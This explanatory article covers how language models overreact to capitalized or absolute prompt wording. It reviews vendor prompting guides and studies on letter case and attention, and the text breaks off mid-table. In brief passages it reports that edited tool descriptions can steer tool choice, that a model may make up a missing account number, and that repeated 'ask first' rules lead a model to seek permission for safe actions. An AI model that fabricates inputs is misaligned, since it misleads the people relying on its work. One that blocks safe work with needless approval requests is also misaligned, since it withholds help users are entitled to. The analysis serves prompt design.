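# Language models' oversensitivity to capitalized, emphatic and keyword-laden instructions

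## What does it mean for a model to overreact to an emphatic instruction?

A language model overreacts to an emphatic instruction when it applies the instruction more widely or more strictly than the writer meant because the writer put it in capitals, labeled it "CRITICAL" or used an absolute word such as "never". In a typical case, a developer gives a model a web search tool and describes it in a line that begins "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when a question needs outside information." A user then asks how many grams there are in a kilogram. The model runs a search even though it could answer without one. The search delays the answer and costs the developer money without improving the answer.

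Developers call this overtriggering, which means that the model performs an instructed action, here a tool call, when it is not wanted. Undertriggering is the opposite fault, in which the model fails to perform the action when it is wanted. Developers often add capitals to a prompt to fix undertriggering. An earlier model kept answering from outdated memory, so the developer rewrote the instruction more emphatically. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to prompting its Claude models, uses both terms and gives "CRITICAL: You MUST" as an example of phrasing to soften for some of those models.

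### How an instruction reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model learns a separate set of numbers for each entry on that list. Land and Meister (2026) point out in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that "The", "the" and "THE" are typically separate and unrelated entries. Many tokenizers also store a word once with a space in front of it and once without, so a single word can have up to six forms. OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer has all six forms for 771 of the 10,000 most frequent English words.

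"NEVER" therefore usually reaches a model as a different token from "never", or as several tokens, and the model has learned any connection between the two from text in which people used both. One exception is a scheme Land and Meister also tested, which turns a capitalized word into a code for capitals followed by the ordinary lowercase token. They based it on attempts to reverse-engineer Anthropic's tokenizer and on examples Anthropic had published, so some Claude models may receive the emphasis and the word as separate tokens.

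The developer's line sits either in the tool's description or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's messages. Either way, it is ordinary text. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under common tool-calling arrangements, a model is given only a tool's name, its description and the list of inputs it takes. The developer writes that description once, without knowing what users will ask, so the capitals are present for every request, including the many to which the instruction is irrelevant.

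How a model responds to capitals depends on its training. A model first learns to predict the next token from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on examples of requests and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning, so that it carries out instructions when it might otherwise just continue the text. Either stage can teach the model that capitals mark something important, but neither includes a rule for how much they should count.

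### A definition by comparison

A model can be called oversensitive to emphasis when the emphasis changes its behavior more than the instruction's intended force warrants. Intended force means how binding the writer meant the instruction to be, and in which cases. Experimenters can measure the effect of emphasis by comparing the same model's behavior on two prompts that differ only in an emphasis marker, meaning a feature such as capitals, bold type or the label "CRITICAL" that signals importance without changing what the writer asks for. The same comparison works for keywords.

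Holding the rest fixed takes care, because even the order in which tools are listed can affect which one a model uses. When Faghih and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two tools with identical functions and descriptions, the model used the first one correctly in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. Always listing the edited description first would have mixed the effect of position with the effect of the edit, so the researchers ran every case in both orders. Models can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a fair comparison uses rates over many requests rather than single replies.

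Intended force is harder to determine because the prompt doesn't always show what the writer wanted. *SMART* (2025) offers a workable substitute. It takes the questions a model can answer correctly without tools and measures the share on which the model calls a tool anyway. This is a fair measure of wasted calls, but not always of overtriggering. A medical publisher, for example, might want the model to search before every answer so that readers get a citation, even when the model already knows the answer. The results also depend on how much the model knows. A newer model usually knows more and needs to search for fewer questions, so if it searches as often as its predecessor, more of its calls will be wasted.

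Models make unnecessary tool calls even without emphatic instructions, so overtriggering alone is not evidence of oversensitivity. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool is irrelevant to the question, leading models call one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate among open-source models reaches 37.5%. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that six small open models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that required one, but correctly held back in only 2% to 42% of the cases where they should have. For example, when a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming it, the model calls the music tool instead of asking which song. Neither study set out to vary emphasis. To tell whether a capitalized instruction is causing needless searches, a developer has to compare it with a plain version of the same instruction.

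### Typography, wording and keywords

Writers who complain about "shouting" in prompts tend to conflate different kinds of changes. Changing "never" to "NEVER" leaves the meaning of the sentence the same, so if a model follows it more strictly, the capitals must be the cause. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed the case of letters in a passage but kept the words, their order and the spacing the same. They capitalized the whole input in one condition and only the relevant phrase in another, which helps separate the effect of capitals from the effect of standing out. The model's input is still not quite constant, since the tokenizer may split capitalized words differently.

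Changing "prefer not to" to "never" changes the request, so a model that used to do the thing occasionally and now does not do it at all has understood the new sentence. Faghih and colleagues measured a case like this. They appended "This function should be called whenever possible." to one of two otherwise identical tools. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool about three times as often as the other (3.02 to 1), while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used it about twice as often (1.96 to 1). The added sentence has no capitals and requests more use, and the models did what it asked. The result does not show whether the sentence leads to needless calls, because each test case required one of the two tools.

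A keyword effect is odder because a word changes the model's behavior regardless of the sentence's meaning. Suppose the system prompt for an insurance assistant includes the sentence "Our critical illness policy covers 40 conditions", and the model searches more often than it does when the policy has another name, although nobody has told it to search. The way to test for this effect is to keep the word "critical" and change the text around it so that the word is no longer part of an instruction about the behavior in question.

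A single edit can involve more than one of these. In Anthropic's example, changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when..." removes a label, capitals and the word "must" together. What writers mean by "must" is a separate question. The edit is reasonable for someone repairing a prompt, but comparing the two versions could not show which change affected the model's behavior. An experiment to find out would also need to test intermediate versions, such as "You must use this tool when..."

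### Why more compliance is not yet overreaction

If capitalizing an instruction makes the model search more often, that may be exactly what the developer wanted. Suppose the old prompt produced a search on 38% of the questions that needed one, and the capitalized prompt produces one on 88%. The capitals have then fixed a fault. Similarly, if a writer meant "never" without exceptions, a rise in obedience from 90% to 99% brings the model's behavior closer to what the writer intended.

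A test made up only of cases where the instruction applies can't reveal overreaction, because any increase in how often the model takes the action looks like an improvement. To detect overreaction, the tester also has to include requests where the instruction's writer would not want the action, and measure how often the model takes it in each set of cases.

An invented numerical example can illustrate this, and it is easiest to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% is about 2, and 12% is about −2. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). Log-odds are useful here because the same increase in log-odds changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. Adding 2.5 to the log-odds raises a rate of 38% to 88%, but raises a rate of 92% only to 99%.

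Suppose that, under a plain instruction, an older model searches on 38% of the questions that need a search and 2% of those that don't (log-odds of −0.5 and −4), while a newer model searches on 92% and 12% (log-odds of 2.5 and −2). Emphasis adds 2.5 to each of these log-odds. The last column gives the total number of missed and unnecessary searches over 100 questions that need a search and 100 that don't.

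| Invented model and prompt | Searches when needed (log-odds) | Searches when not needed (log-odds) | Mistakes in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, plain | 38% (−0.5) | 2% (−4) | 64 |
| Older, emphatic | 88% (2) | 18% (−1.5) | 30 |
| Newer, plain | 92% (2.5) | 12% (−2) | 20 |
| Newer, emphatic | 99% (5) | 62% (0.5) | 63 |

On the older model, the capitals cut mistakes by more than half, despite adding some needless searches. On the newer model, they triple the mistakes. The newer model responds to the capitals exactly as the older one did, and it is better at distinguishing questions that need a search from those that don't, with a gap of 4.5 between its two log-odds, compared with 3.5 for the older model. But it was already close to right without the capitals, so they could prevent few missed searches and cause many needless ones.

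### A stronger response or a higher starting point

When a developer moves the old prompt to the newer model, needless searches jump from 18% to 62% because the newer model has a higher starting point. The developer may well conclude that it is more sensitive to capitals, which is false in this example but could be true of another model. A different newer model could start exactly where the older one did, at 38% and 2%, but respond more strongly to emphasis, which would add 4.5 instead of 2.5. Under the emphatic prompt it would search on 98% of the questions that need it and 62% of those that do not, almost the same as the newer model in the table. Both models are oversensitive by the definition above, since neither change matches what the writer wanted.

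The difference matters when a developer removes the capitals. The model with the higher starting point falls back to 92% and 12%, which most developers would accept. The model with the stronger response falls back to 38% and 2%, so it undertriggers again and the developer needs a gentler way of asking.

The example assumes that emphasis shifts both kinds of question equally. Real models may not do exactly that, but something close to a uniform shift does occur. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, studied models that hold a list of a user's preferences and must decide which ones apply to a request. In one dataset, a small model, Ministral-3-8B, correctly set aside 84% of the inapplicable preferences when asked only for that decision. When asked to decide and then write an answer, it set aside 19%. These counts cannot show whether the model had become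 worse at telling the cases apart or only more inclined to apply preferences, so the researchers read the log-odds of "apply" against "suppress" from the model's output. Across four models and three datasets, also asking for an answer shifted the average log-odds toward "apply" by between 0.3 and 5.2, but hardly changed the models' ability to rank applicable preferences above inapplicable ones.

Jang and colleagues also ran a control in which the second step was only to write "Task completed.", and most of the shift toward "apply" disappeared. When they subtracted the estimated shift from Ministral-3-8B's scores before it decided, the share of preferences it correctly set aside on that dataset rose from 15% to 71%. These experiments did not test capitals, and they used open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They do show that a large rise in unwanted actions can come from a shift toward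 acting while the model's underlying judgment stays intact.

Shi and colleagues describe tool calls in similar terms. In their account, a model's decision depends on the balance between internal signals for and against calling a tool, plus a constant that favors calling even when the signals are equal. They found this lean in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had not been instruction-tuned, so a high starting point need not come from training in obedience. They also tried to increase restraint by adding a plain sentence to the prompt, with no words in capitals, telling the model to ask before acting when a request lacks necessary details. On Ministral-3-8B, correct restraint rose from 42% to 87%, but calls in the cases that required one also changed, falling from 92% to 36%, a drop of about 3 in log-odds.

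The published hints about commercial models are mixed. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models, which suggests a stronger response. It also says that tools which undertriggered before are now likely to trigger appropriately in Opus 4.6, which suggests a higher starting point. The starting point doesn't rise with every release, however. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes that later model as inclined to favor reasoning over tool calls. The same guide discusses code review in which developers had told the model to "be conservative" in reporting bugs. Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the bugs, then leave out those it judges too minor, so a developer who counts reported bugs could mistake closer obedience for a loss of skill.

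To tell whether a newer model responds more strongly to the marker or just takes the action more often even without it, researchers need to run both the older and the newer model, with and without the marker, on requests that call for the action and requests that do not. A developer's complaint that a new model overtriggers on an old prompt covers only one of those combinations, the new model with the marker on requests that do not call for the action.

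## How has developers' advice on emphatic prompts changed?

In January 2024, Xavier Amatriain wrote in *Prompt Design and Engineering*, a survey of prompting techniques, that capitals and exclamation marks work. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were advising developers to remove much of that emphasis, because wording that had helped older models was making some newer ones do too much. Both companies base the advice on internal testing and customers' experience. They give few numbers to support it, and none from a test that changed only the emphasis.

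### OpenAI's guides to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model released in April 2025, contains an early caution about capitals. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which were more inclined to guess what a writer wanted. For a prompt that isn't working, OpenAI advises developers to look first for conflicting or mistaken instructions and then to add examples. Later in the same procedure, it describes capitals as "generally not necessary", along with bribes and tips, meaning promises of a reward for a good answer. It suggests adding them only if a particular prompt needs them, and warns that in existing prompts they could make GPT-4.1 attend to the instruction "too strictly".

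OpenAI doesn't illustrate that last point, but it describes a related problem that doesn't involve capitals. Suppose the prompt says "you must call a tool before responding to the user", and the model lacks a detail that the tool requires, such as an account number. The model may make one up or leave the field empty, because the instruction doesn't let it reply without calling the tool. OpenAI recommends adding an exception that tells the model to ask the user for the missing information. Its sample prompt for a phone company's support agent includes this exception directly below a rule that still begins with "Always", so the rule is narrower but no less strict.

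GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes in unusual detail how one company softened an emphatic prompt. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had tested the model before its release. One section of Cursor's system prompt, labeled "maximize_context_understanding", began "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and told the model to get "the FULL picture before replying". This worked well with older models, which needed prompting to be thorough. GPT-5 gathers information without such prompting, and on small tasks it often searched repeatedly when its internal knowledge was enough. Cursor dropped "maximize_" from the label and toned down the language about thoroughness. Its team then found GPT-5 better at choosing when to search and when to rely on internal knowledge.

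The excerpts OpenAI prints from the two versions differ in content as well as tone. The old instruction applied before every reply, but under the new one, the model should gather more information if it isn't confident in an edit that may only partly satisfy the user. The old wording also encouraged clarifying questions, while the new wording discourages the model from asking for help if it can find the answer itself. A careful human assistant would also search less under the new instructions, even if they were in capitals.

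Cursor also pushed GPT-5 harder in other areas. The model sometimes stopped during long tasks to ask what to do next, so Cursor told it to "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan. It wrote terse code with single-letter variable names, so Cursor asked for more verbose code. Cursor was correcting the model's habits one at a time, and GPT-5 was already thorough. OpenAI likewise attributes the extra searching to the model's natural tendency to gather context. This is the higher starting point in the earlier invented example. OpenAI doesn't claim that GPT-5 reacts more strongly to the word "THOROUGH" in capitals.

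In the same guide, OpenAI warns about contradictory instructions. GPT-4.1 tended to follow the later of two conflicting instructions in a prompt. GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working toward an answer, to try to reconcile them, so OpenAI says contradictory prompts can harm its performance more than that of other models. The example is a scheduling assistant for a clinic. One rule forbids it from ever booking an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, while another tells it to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. It must also "always" look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, yet in an emergency it must tell the patient to call 911 immediately.

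Absolute words cause much of this trouble. If the writer had asked the assistant to look up the profile first "in ordinary cases", the emergency rule would read as an exception. Because the prompt says "always", the two rules conflict. The writer probably never meant the lookup to delay an emergency call. A model that hesitates over the conflict is therefore giving "always" more force than the writer intended, even though the only word in capitals is "EMERGENCY".

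OpenAI kept recommending capitals where it expected a model to do too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* quotes a suggested prompt that begins "You MUST plan extensively before each function call". The prompt accompanies advice on a mode in which GPT-5.1 produces no reasoning tokens and behaves more like earlier models. The same sentence appeared earlier in the GPT-4.1 guide, which also contained the caution about capitals.

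### Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It warns that both models "might now overtrigger" if a prompt was written to fix undertriggering, where a model uses tools or skills too rarely. Skills are packaged instructions that the model loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic advises developers to "soften any aggressive language", for example by cutting "CRITICAL: You MUST" from the front of "use this tool when...".

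This edit comes closer to a pure change of emphasis than Cursor's did, because it keeps the developer's condition after "when", which describes the cases that call for the tool. Anthropic doesn't report how often either model overtriggered before or after the change.

Elsewhere in its guidance for Opus 4.6, Anthropic attributes the same problem to sentences with no emphasis markers. It says, this time without a "might", that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overtriggering. It also tells developers to replace "Default to using [tool]" with an instruction to use the tool when it would help the model understand the problem. Both of the discouraged sentences explicitly call for more tool use. If the model remains too eager after these changes, Anthropic suggests lowering its effort setting, which controls how much work it puts into a request. Lowering the setting doesn't change the prompt's wording,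 so the suggestion would make little sense if the wording were the only cause.

The warning about "CRITICAL" also covers few models. It names Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and only Opus 4.6 is still among the 16 current models listed on Anthropic's page. A somewhat broader note on migrating older prompts says that Claude 4.6 models, including Sonnet 4.6, are more proactive and might overtrigger on instructions their predecessors needed. Anthropic asks readers to treat any technique that names a specific model as measured on that model, and to run their own tests before applying it to another, so the page is not proof that all recent Claude models overreact to capitals.

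### Fewer absolute rules and shorter prompts

During 2026 the advice widened from individual emphatic phrases to whole prompts. OpenAI had published its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* by 28 April, when *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 Prompting Guide* (2026) summarized it. In the guide, OpenAI explains that older prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. In GPT-5.5 prompts, those instructions can add noise, keep the model from finding a better method or make its answers mechanical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI wants developers to start over with the smallest prompt that does the job, then adjust it using representative examples.

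The GPT-5.5 guide also advises developers to avoid unnecessary absolute rules, such as those using "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" or "only". OpenAI recommends keeping these words for requirements that hold in every case, such as a safety rule or a field that the output has to contain. For judgment calls, such as whether to search, ask a question or keep working, it prefers rules that tell the model what to base the decision on.

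OpenAI's list capitalizes two of its four words but treats all four alike. A word from the list belongs in a prompt only if the rule it expresses has no exceptions. Changing "ALWAYS search first" to "always search first" would therefore not satisfy the advice, while "NEVER delete the customer's account" would. The advice is to state rules accurately, and it would be sound even for a model unaffected by capitalization.

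Anthropic gave similar advice for Claude Fable 5 in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. The guide was out by 10 June 2026, the date of a set of migration notes called *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026). In the guide, Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for this one and can make its output worse. It advises developers to consider removing old instructions if the model does better without them. It also says that one short request for brevity works as well on Fable 5 as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. On 3 July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) passed on a similar tip, that it was better to let Fable judge when automated tests were worth writing than to tell it to run them only for larger features and skip them for small changes to text or design.

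Later that month, OpenAI gave its advice for GPT-5.6 in a guide that it revised on 22 July, according to *GPT-5.6's New Prompting Guide* (2026). As of 27 July, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* had no general rule about "always" and "never" like the one for GPT-5.5, nor does a later version. Its nearest equivalent is a warning about repetition. GPT-5.6 can work through a long task without supervision, and developers want it to stop before doing anything destructive. OpenAI tells them to state each such rule once, because repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model seek permission for safe and expected actions.

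Repeating an instruction can emphasize it, since the second copy adds weight without adding content. The remark about GPT-5.6 is therefore one of the closest in any of the guides to a claim of oversensitivity as defined earlier. A prompt writer says several times that dangerous steps need approval, and the model asks for approval of harmless ones. But repeated instructions are seldom exact copies. If "ask first" appears under a heading about publishing code and again under one about editing files, the second instance extends the rule to editing files, and the model may just be following it.

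OpenAI also warns that "Be concise", though not an aggressive instruction, can make GPT-5.6's answers too short because the model is already more concise than GPT-5.5. Similarly, older prompts made GPT-5 gather too much context because it already gathered more by default.

### The cut to Claude Code's system prompt

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger edit to the system prompt of Claude Code, its agent that reads, writes and runs code for developers. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, writes that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

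Anthropic removed some strict wording. Early versions of Claude Code had to avoid disasters such as deleted files, so Anthropic gave the model strong guidance that, Shihipar admits, "might not always be true". One passage told Claude to write no code comments by default and "never" to write multi-line comment blocks. That was wrong for some requests, because unusually complex code can need a long comment and users have their own preferences. Anthropic accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments without such guidance. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

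A writer who expects a model to follow a rule only some of the time may compensate with this kind of strict wording, stating the rule more strongly than she means it to get roughly the behavior she wants. A newer model that follows the rule every time will then apply it more strictly than she intended. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with how the model handles capitals or the word "never."

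Emphatic instructions also caused conflicts. Anthropic read records of its own staff's sessions and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's message had come from different people at different times. Shihipar says Claude could generally work out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so. His claim is milder than OpenAI's about GPT-5, and he doesn't say that Claude tended to follow the capitalized instruction over the other.

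The 80% cut changed much more than the prompt's tone. Anthropic also removed examples of how to use tools, because they confined the newest models to the methods shown. It deleted instructions that it had given in both the system prompt and a tool's description. It moved detailed guidance on code review and on checking finished work into skills, which Claude can load when a task needs them.

The finding of "no measurable loss" is also no evidence that the deleted text had been causing overreaction, since the scores would have stayed the same if the text had been doing nothing. It is weak evidence about rules meant for rare disasters, too. Suppose, for example, that an evaluation has 500 independent tasks and the model solves 80% of them. Chance alone gives that score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If a deleted rule mattered in one task out of 200, losing it could lower the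 score by at most half a point, which is too little to detect. The finding does support the narrower conclusion that Opus 5 and Fable 5 could do the kind of coding work that Anthropic tests without most of the instructions that came with their predecessors.

In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests with GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut total tokens by 41% to 66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and warns that they will vary with the work. The leaner prompts had fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, but OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed. It recommends removing one group of instructions or examples at a time and rerunning the same tests after each removal, which could separate the effects.

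### Newer models that need more prompting

Anthropic's advice on self-checking is nearly opposite for two models released within weeks of each other, so the guides don't show a steady trend toward models that need fewer instructions. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work well, and verification instructions carried over from prompts for earlier models can make it check too much, which uses extra time and tokens. Anthropic recommends that developers delete these instructions from Opus 5 prompts rather than reword them. For long tasks on Fable 5, it recommends explicit instructions to self-verify at a set interval. A developer who uses one prompt for both models will therefore have the wrong instruction for one of them.

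Fable 5 can undertrigger, too. Anthropic suggests giving it a tool for showing the user messages during long jobs, but notes that the model rarely calls this tool unless the system prompt also tells it to. Its successor, Fable 5.1, calls search and retrieval tools less often at the lowest effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. A developer who pared down a search instruction to stop overtriggering on Opus 4.6 might have to strengthen it again for Fable 5.1 at that setting.

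In Anthropic's testing, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking first at medium effort and above, so Anthropic advises developers to lower the effort setting instead. This suggests that later models aren't simply becoming more sensitive to everything in the system prompt, since the instruction should then have had more effect on Fable 5.2 than on earlier models.

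Settings can also have effects similar to those of emphatic wording. OpenAI's notes on GPT-5.5 say that raising the reasoning effort can lead to unnecessary searching when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point. A developer who moves an old emphatic prompt to a new model and raises the effort at the same time won't know which change produced the extra searches.

### Capitals in the developers' own samples

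Anthropic advises developers to soften "CRITICAL: You MUST", but sample prompts on the same page use plenty of capitals and other emphasis. One, meant to stop Claude from guessing about code, includes the instruction "you MUST read the file before answering" for whenever a user refers to a specific file. A sample on formatting includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". Another, on web design, ends with the reminder that it is "critical that you think outside the box!"

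These samples show that Anthropic doesn't treat capitals as harmful everywhere. Its warning covers prompts that developers wrote to overcome undertriggering, so converting every prompt to lowercase would go well beyond it. The sample about files suggests one reason capitals may do little harm in some places. When a user names a file and asks about it, reading the file is nearly always right, so the model would rarely follow the instruction when it shouldn't. The instruction about lists includes exceptions, allowing a list if the items are truly separate or the user asks for one.

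However, the samples don't show that capitals help, because Anthropic gives no results for the same prompts in lowercase. Some of the wording may be left over from when models needed it. Anthropic has already added a caution to the formatting sample. It says that because Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, a block like this can suppress structure that the content needs, and it advises developers to delete the block or use a shorter rule. The capitals may not have contributed to this problem, since the block contains several sentences discouraging formatting.

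Anthropic uses no capitals for emphasis in its sample text about children's doses of over-the-counter medicine, the sample where a mistake could do the most damage. Developers are meant to copy the text exactly, and it comes in versions for different models. The rules are flat statements, such as that Claude "doesn't give a number from memory" if it can't find the product's label. Anthropic evidently thought an important rule didn't need "NEVER". The versions differ in what they tell Claude to do, and Anthropic publishes no scores for them, so comparing them can't establish whether the calm style works better.

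OpenAI's sample prompts also depart from its advice. Its GPT-4.1 guide says capitals are generally unnecessary, but includes the prompt that OpenAI used to get its best score for that model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One sentence of the prompt, entirely in capitals, assures the model that it can solve the problem without the internet. The prompt also tells the model "NEVER" to end its turn without a solution. OpenAI also reports that three short reminders, two of which contain capitals, raised its internal score on the benchmark by close to 20%.

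That figure is about the closest any of the guides comes to reporting a measured benefit from an emphatic prompt, but OpenAI compared prompts with and without the reminders, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis. The reminders told the model to keep working until it had solved the problem, to use its tools when unsure and to plan before each call, which are useful instructions with or without emphasis. Every task in the benchmark is also a bug that needs fixing, so a model would seldom lose points for persisting too long or using its tools too freely.

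### How much weight the advice can bear

Unlike outside researchers, developers of commercial models can run the same tests on a new model and its predecessor before release, and they hear from customers whose prompts stop working. When two competing companies independently tell users that prompts written to push older models make newer ones overdo things, the effect is probably real. Admitting this is also inconvenient for the companies, because customers who buy the new model have to rewrite their prompts. However, "more responsive to the system prompt" is a flattering way to describe a model that calls tools too often, and readers can't check the description against the companies' tests.

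What the guides can't do is separate emphasis from everything that developers changed along with it.

| Reported change | Emphasis removed | What else changed | Result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's prompt for GPT-5, from OpenAI | "THOROUGH", "FULL", "maximize_" | When to gather information, and whether to ask the user | Better choices about tools, without figures |
| Rewording for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, from Anthropic | "CRITICAL", capitals | The word "must" | None |
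| Leaner prompts for GPT-5.6, from OpenAI | Repeated instructions | Examples and tool descriptions | Scores up roughly 10% to 15% |
| Claude Code's system prompt, from Anthropic | Some strict rules, repeated instructions | Examples, tools, and guidance moved into skills | No measurable loss in coding |

The table gives test results for only the two broadest edits, and none for the narrowest. A developer can reasonably adopt any of these changes, but they are weak evidence about capitals because something other than typography could explain the improvement in each case.

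The companies' explanations also refer more often to the model's habits than to how it interprets emphasis. OpenAI says that GPT-5 already gathered context eagerly and that GPT-5.6 was already concise, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 already checked its work. The main exceptions are Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more responsive to the system prompt and OpenAI's brief remark that capitals or bribes could make GPT-4.1 attend to an instruction too strictly. But Anthropic's statement concerns the system prompt as a whole, so it would be equally true of a model that responded more strongly to every instruction, plain or emphatic.

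The advice also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has its own sections on migration and prompting, and Anthropic's entry for Fable 5.2 lists "prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models" among the things that behave differently. (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.) A warning written for Opus 4.6 in early 2026 may be a poor guide to a model released that autumn. A developer with a working prompt would learn more from testing it on the new model with and without the emphasis than from the old warning.

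## Do capital letters change how a model processes text?

Capital letters change how much attention some small, open models give to a word. Dillitzer and colleagues changed only the case of the text in benchmark questions, so their experiment isolates the effect of typography better than any of the edits in the developers' guides. When the correct answer was in capitals, ordinary models gave it more attention and scored higher. However, the experiment included no capitalized rules, and some of the extra attention may come from the way tokenizers split capitalized words.

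### What attention weights measure

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head lets a token draw information from itself and the tokens before it. The head gives each of those tokens a score, s_i, and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Token i's weight is e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j), where the sum covers all the available tokens. If four tokens each score 0, each has a weight of 25%. Raising one score to 1 increases that token's weight to 47.5% and reduces the others to 17.5% each, because one weight can rise only if others fall.

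A model can have hundreds of attention heads, and researchers often average their attention weights to get one figure per token. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, averages over the heads and over all the positions that attend to the token.

An attention weight sets how much of a token's information a head passes on. It doesn't show that the information changed the answer, because the token may carry little relevant information or later layers may not use it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) warns that attention weights are often unreliable as explanations of a model's behavior. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) randomly shuffled the attention weights of text classifiers, and in one example the output changed by a median of only 0.006. Those classifiers were much simpler than current language models, so the figure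 doesn't apply to them, but the result is a good reason not to equate attention with influence. The direct way to measure a token's influence is to remove it and run the model again, which is called ablation.

### An experiment with letter case

Dillitzer and colleagues tested nine text models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters, plus four models that also take images. Their main text benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice, and SQuADv2, which has questions about a passage. In each item, they changed the case of the correct answer, the surrounding text, or both, using fifteen patterns. Some patterns put the answer in capitals, while others put it in alternating case, like "tArGeT", or capitalized only the first letter of each word. A reversed condition put the answer in lowercase and everything around it in capitals.

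According to the paper's appendix, the researchers measured attention while the model processed the prompt, before it generated anything. They averaged the final layer's attention weights across heads and discarded those on the system prompt and special tokens. They then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1 and summed those on the answer.

The first model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, put about 4.2% of its attention on the answer when the text had its normal case. Capitalizing only the answer raised that share by 2.06 percentage points (a relative increase of about half), and putting only the answer in alternating case raised it by 2.77 points (about two-thirds).

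Contrast with the surrounding text can't fully explain the effect. In the reversed condition, a lowercase answer surrounded by capitals also stands out, but its share of attention rose by only about 0.3 points. When the entire text was in capitals, so that nothing stood out, the answer's share still rose by 1.16 points. Most of that increase came from SQuADv2, where capitalizing everything raised the answer's share from 2.9% to 5.5%, about as much as capitalizing only the answer did. On MMLU-Pro, capitalizing everything made almost no difference.

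The researchers use the reversed condition as a check and conclude that de-emphasizing an answer draws attention away from it, but their tables give little support for this. In the seven non-reasoning text models, the lowercase answer lost at most a few hundredths of a point on average, and in Mistral-7B it gained about half a point.

### What happened to accuracy

Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the correct answer was in capitals and the surrounding text in lowercase. Because the capitals marked the correct answer, a model could score well by picking the capitalized option without knowing the subject, so the gain isn't evidence that capitals help a model think. It does suggest that capitals pull a model toward the marked option, which is closer to the worry about overreaction. A direct test would capitalize a single wrong option and count how often the model chose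 it, but none of the fifteen patterns does this.

In the reversed condition, all the wrong options were in capitals and the right one was not. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by about 1.3 points on average, although its attention to the answer did not fall. Capitals are unlikely to have made the text harder to process, since accuracy rose by about 0.8 points when everything was in capitals. A bias toward the capitalized wrong options would fit both results.

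These differences are small, and some of the samples are small too. ARC-Challenge scores change in steps of about 0.85 points, which implies about 117 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's gain there is one extra correct answer. The MMLU-Pro results are more reliable because the steps in its scores imply about 1,200 questions.

Alternating case lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by up to 2.88 points, even though it attracted the most attention. Llama-3.1-8B had both the largest average gain in the study, 8.95 points with the answer in capitals, and the largest average loss, 13.96 points with the answer in alternating case. The table below covers four models and uses only the patterns that left the surrounding text unchanged, so its figures for alternating case differ slightly from those maximum losses. Except for Qwen2.5-7B's attention figures, the values are averages calculated from the published scores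 on the three benchmarks.

| Model | Attention, answer in capitals | Accuracy, answer in capitals | Attention, answer in alternating case | Accuracy, answer in alternating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1 | +1.32 | +2.8 | −2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1 | +4.23 | +1.9 | −1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.9 | +8.88 | +1.4 | −7.72 |
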